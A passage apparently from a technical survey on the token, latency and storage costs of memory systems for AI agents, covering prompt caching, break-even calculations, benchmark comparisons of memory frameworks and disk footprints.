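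Leaving out the memory system's own calls can make memory look much cheaper than it is. *When Does Memory Help?* included the cost of every call. On its easiest customer-support tasks, an episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a store of extracted facts, and $0.00126 when the agent reread all earlier transcripts. In an earlier version, hand-written patterns extracted the facts for free, and each additional solved task seemed to cost about $0.00006. When a model extracted them, the cost was about $0.0002, which is still tiny but more than three times as much. Both per-task figures are calculated from the reported ratios.

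*Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) argues that checking a memory when it is written is worth the extra tokens, because the agent checks it once, can read it many times, and avoids errors that would harm later tasks. This argument is good if the agent reads the memory, but in Continual-ARC, OpenClaw almost never opened the notes it had written about a task.

### Discounts for repeated text

*Prompt caching* lowers the price of sending the same text repeatedly. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that text and charges less for it. The match ends at the first difference, so if a word changes near the top of the prompt, the provider charges full price for everything after it.

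In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt caching on research agents with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. They ran 40 sessions per condition with each of four models. The best caching method for each model cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token of a reply by 6% to 31%, compared with a baseline in which a random identifier at the start of the prompt prevented any cache reuse. Most of the saving came from caching the standing instructions. Caching the whole conversation instead made GPT-4o about 9% slower to start replying.

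A memory that shortens the prompt can make it more expensive if it prevents caching. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A 60,000-token history that only grows at the end then costs as much at each step as 6,000 new tokens. If the harness replaces that history with a 10,000-token summary and rewrites the summary at every step, the prompt is a sixth as long, but all 10,000 tokens are charged at full price.

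Harness designers can avoid some of this cost by putting changing notes after the fixed instructions and rewriting them less often. In *Use and Disuse*, the Hippocam system leaves earlier text unchanged between reorganisations so that the provider can reuse it from cache. Reorganisation still accounted for 34.0% of its cost on the tool-use tasks, and the first calls after each reorganisation for another 10.8%, though those calls also did work on the task. Caching helps less with tasks that return after a long gap, because providers delete cached text after five minutes to 24 hours.

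### When a memory pays for itself

If memory doesn't change the quality of the work, the number of returns it needs to break even is

n = W / (s − r)

where W is the cost of writing, checking and maintaining the memory, s is the saving each time the agent reuses it, and r is the cost of retrieving, reading and carrying it each time. All three must use the same unit, such as tokens or dollars.

Suppose an agent uses 60,000 tokens to write and check a procedure. Each time the task recurs, the agent uses 5,000 tokens to read the procedure and saves 20,000 tokens of exploration, for a net saving of 15,000. The memory breaks even after 60,000 / 15,000 = 4 reuses, and after ten it has saved 90,000 tokens overall. If the procedure becomes outdated after the third reuse, the agent will have used 15,000 more tokens than it would have without the memory.

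The break-even point depends heavily on how often the agent finds the right procedure. If it spends the 5,000 tokens on every return but finds the right procedure on only half of them, the average saving falls to 10,000 tokens and breaking even takes 12 returns. If it finds the procedure on a quarter of returns, it never breaks even. In Continual-ARC, prime-agent listed the right note on 40 of 154 returns (26%). In the original example, spending another 5,000 tokens per return on maintenance would also raise the break-even point from four returns to six.

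*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar formula and stresses that it assumes equal quality. Measured cases often don't meet that condition. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* compared prebuilt memories with DCI-Lite, an agent that searches the raw records when a question arrives. On questions about agents' past trajectories, the paper puts the break-even point at about two questions for LightMem, which stores summaries, and about 32 for HippoRAG, which builds a graph of facts. But on trajectories from web tasks, DCI-Lite scored 37.2%, HippoRAG 28.6% and LightMem 25.3%, so any savings from the prebuilt memories came with worse answers.

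The figure of 32 is also doubtful. The paper's cost table lists 12,800 tokens per question for HippoRAG, not counting the build, and 8,800 for DCI-Lite. On those numbers, HippoRAG always uses more tokens in total than DCI-Lite, however many questions share the store. It could save tokens only compared with an agent that reads the full history, which uses 32,800 per question.

*When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a case where memory was the wrong choice. Its agents worked from short patient records that were later revised. Keeping a memory and repairing it after each revision took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the record. On average, none of the memory methods used fewer total tokens than rereading within 20 later uses. One version saved 12.6 tokens per use, but it would have needed about 652 uses to make up for its fixed overhead of 8,213 tokens. Its prompts seem to have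 been shorter only because the memory had dropped laboratory results.

### Solving more tasks at a higher price each

Breaking even is too strict a test if memory lets the agent solve tasks it would otherwise fail. Cost per solved task is the total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. It rises whenever memory increases the total cost by a larger percentage than it increases the number of successes.

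| Invented example, 100 tasks | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Total cost | $100 | $150 |
| Tasks solved | 50 | 60 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.00 | $2.50 |

Memory raised success by 20% and cost by 50%. The ten additional solutions cost $50, or $5 each. That would be worth paying if a person would otherwise spend an hour on each failure, but not if a plain retry would solve the same tasks for $2 each.

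In *MemDev-Bench*, giving the agent full trajectories of recent work on the same project slightly increased the number of previously failed tasks it solved, but used about 83 million input tokens per solved task. The five memory systems used at most 19 million per solved task, and three of them had higher success rates than the full-trajectory approach (both token figures are calculated from the published figures). Caching would probably narrow the price gap, because much of a long trajectory is repeated text.

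A more expensive memory system may also be less accurate. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the memory system with the highest running cost had the second-smallest gain. He et al. compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval from raw conversations, using three models and three benchmarks. Retrieval could search twice per question. The memory systems did better in only 9 of 99 comparisons (counted from the published scores), and they generally cost more. The questions were about past conversations, and many only required finding the right passage, so memory systems may do less badly against retrieval on tasks where an agent has to act.

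### Seconds of waiting for small gains

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, timed eight memory systems. The times below include answering a question and a share of the time spent building the memory. The quality score averages six measures from two benchmarks of questions about long conversations. The researchers rescaled each measure between its lowest and highest values, so one point on the score is not a percentage point of accuracy.

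| Memory system | Quality score | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| LightMem | 48.3 | 3.67 |
| MemoChat | 28.0 | 15.4 |
| MemTree | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | 57.7 | 17.9 |
| MemoryOS | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| Mem0 | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| Cognee | over 84 | 116.5 |
| Zep | over 84 | 155.1 |

MemoryOS took 25 seconds longer than LightMem and scored 34 points higher. Cognee took 88 seconds longer than MemoryOS and scored only two or three points higher. Longer processing did not reliably improve quality, since Mem0 took almost ten times as long as LightMem and scored less than half as high.

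Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much of the store each update touches. MemTree arranges memories in a tree and updates only the branch that a new memory joins. Systems that revise relations across a whole graph, or rewrite the whole memory, do more work at each update. On a benchmark with much longer documents, LightMem took 17.3 seconds per question, MemTree 116.7 and MemoryOS 490, so MemoryOS's good position in the table may not hold for large amounts of text.

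Users don't necessarily wait this long, because a harness can often build the memory in the background. Token counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. When *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compared ways of reading a small memory, searching it and then summarising the results cut the memory text in the prompt from 730 tokens to 44, but raised the time per question from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds and made the answers slightly worse. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, HippoRAG took about 12,600 seconds to process 2,000 passages, compared with about 1,400 for LightMem. Much of HippoRAG's delay came from processing independent passages one after another, which engineers could fix without changing the method.

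### What agents leave on disk

A note takes up a few kilobytes, but the harness may also save logs, checkpoints (copies of the agent's state for resuming later) and several copies of every file the agent has read. Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured these leftovers with AgentFootprint, a benchmark from July 2026. It has six measures:

- *Total retention* is the number of bytes left after a run.
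- *Composition* divides them into checkpoints, logs, conversation records and other files.
- The *duplication factor* is how many times the average byte of content appears.
- The *growth exponent* α describes how storage grows with the number of rounds T, in proportion to T^α. Doubling the rounds doubles the storage if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 2.
- *Compressibility* is how much a standard compression program shrinks the files.
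- *Reconstructability* scores from 0 to 3 whether the files are enough to rebuild the conversation the model saw.

In the main test, agents answered questions about ten documents totalling 600 kilobytes. Eight agent frameworks ran the same tasks with the same model and tools. The growth exponent comes from a separate test in which the agent kept rereading one small file.

| Framework | Left on disk per task | Duplication factor | Growth exponent | Reconstructability | After removing duplicates |
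|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | 1.74 | 3 | 0.50 MB |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 8.4 | 1.95 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 MB | 1.8 | 1.15 | 3 | 0.36 MB |
| Agno | 1.15 MB | 2.5 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.06 MB |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 MB | 4.2 | 1.88 | 3 | 0.09 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 0 | | | 0 | |

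LangGraph stored 15.7 times as much data as CrewAI, though agents using either framework answered every question correctly. CrewAI saves too little to rebuild the conversation, so the OpenAI Agents SDK is a fairer comparison. It matched LangGraph's reconstructability score with about a fifteenth of the data.

Some of these differences could come from agents behaving differently. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed one identical session through the seven frameworks that save anything, and the amount stored still differed by a factor of 6.7, mainly because some frameworks save the same material more often. If a framework saves the full history after every round, a file that the agent reads once per round appears once in the first save, twice in the second and so on. After 200 rounds, the framework has saved 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 copies, which take up about 40 MB for a 2-kilobyte file. The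 measured total for LangGraph was higher, at 323 MB, because the saved history contains more than the file. Frameworks that limit what they save each round stored between 1.4 and 36.4 MB.

Storing each distinct block of content only once reduced the data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 without lowering any reconstructability score. Ordinary measurements can miss this duplication. The researchers found a factor of only 1.01 when they looked for duplicates in LangGraph's raw database files, because the database splits and reformats text before storing it.

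Most of this data isn't memory that an agent will read on a later task. When the researchers turned off saving in five frameworks, accuracy on the short tasks stayed about the same, but nobody could resume or inspect the runs. Saved records matter more for offline reviews such as the Mt. Moon correction, which depended on them.

At 10,000 tasks a day, LangGraph's default would add 51 gigabytes daily, compared with 3.1 gigabytes for a version that keeps only the history. Disk space is cheap, so Yu and colleagues are more concerned with obligations to keep or delete data. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, deleting the agent's note is not enough if old checkpoints still contain copies.

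### Savings from fewer steps and shorter prompts

Memory can offset some of this overhead by saving steps on familiar tasks. Coati's phone agent, for example, saved about 12 steps on a route it had already learned. If each step used about 13,000 tokens, as M3A's did in MemGUI-Bench, repeating the route once would save about 150,000 tokens. If the memory took 60,000 tokens to write, its first use would save more than that.

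An agent can take fewer steps and still use more tokens. In *MemDev-Bench*, full trajectories shortened the attempts, but the input at every step included the trajectories, so total input rose. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) found that every memory agent it tested used more tokens per task than the agent without memory.

Anthropic's wiki of company documents saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but the documents it was built from contained 420 million. If the agents that built the wiki had read everything just once, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as they read. Claude's answers also improved, but the token savings alone would be a poor reason to build a wiki for a few hundred questions.

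Anthropic's 2025 announcement *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a larger saving. It introduced a memory tool, which lets Claude keep files between sessions, and *context editing*, which removes old tool calls and results from the prompt when the context window is nearly full. On Anthropic's own set of search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two together improved it by 39%. Adding the memory tool therefore accounts for 10 of the 39 points, or an improvement of about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29). Anthropic didn't report a test of the memory tool alone, the number of tasks or any margin of error.

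The announcement also reports that context editing cut token use by 84% over a 100-turn web search. The editing took place within a single session, so this is not a saving from persistent memory. The cost may have fallen by less than 84%, because removing text from the middle of a prompt prevents the provider from reusing its earlier processing of the text after that point.

### Costs that grow with the store

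The number of tokens an agent uses to read notes and keep them in context doesn't have to grow with the memory store. A harness can limit both the number and the length of the notes it puts in the prompt, as Claude Code does with its main memory file. Without a limit, token use can grow quickly, as it did when Continual-ARC put all of an agent's saved files into every prompt.

Reorganising notes can take much more work. If a model compares each new note with every existing one, writing 1,000 notes takes 499,500 comparisons, and doubling the number of notes roughly quadruples that figure. Comparing each new note with only its five closest matches takes about 5,000, although the model may then miss a contradiction in a note that looks unrelated. Searching also takes more work as the store grows, but a good index keeps the increase small.

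Disk use grows with every task unless the harness deletes memories. Deletion doesn't necessarily reduce performance, since Xiong and colleagues' hospital-records agent performed just as well after the harness removed memories the agent rarely used.

Limiting a memory's size limits how many tokens a model has to read, but the memory can still make the model perform worse. In one test in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Mem0 stored notes from a growing number of training conversations, and a model answered the same 50 questions at intervals. Compared with an empty memory, the model's score was 7.1 points higher after 64 conversations but 13.9 points lower after 256, when the store still held fewer than 4,000 tokens. Regular reorganisation cut the store to about half that size, but the model still did worse than with no memory.
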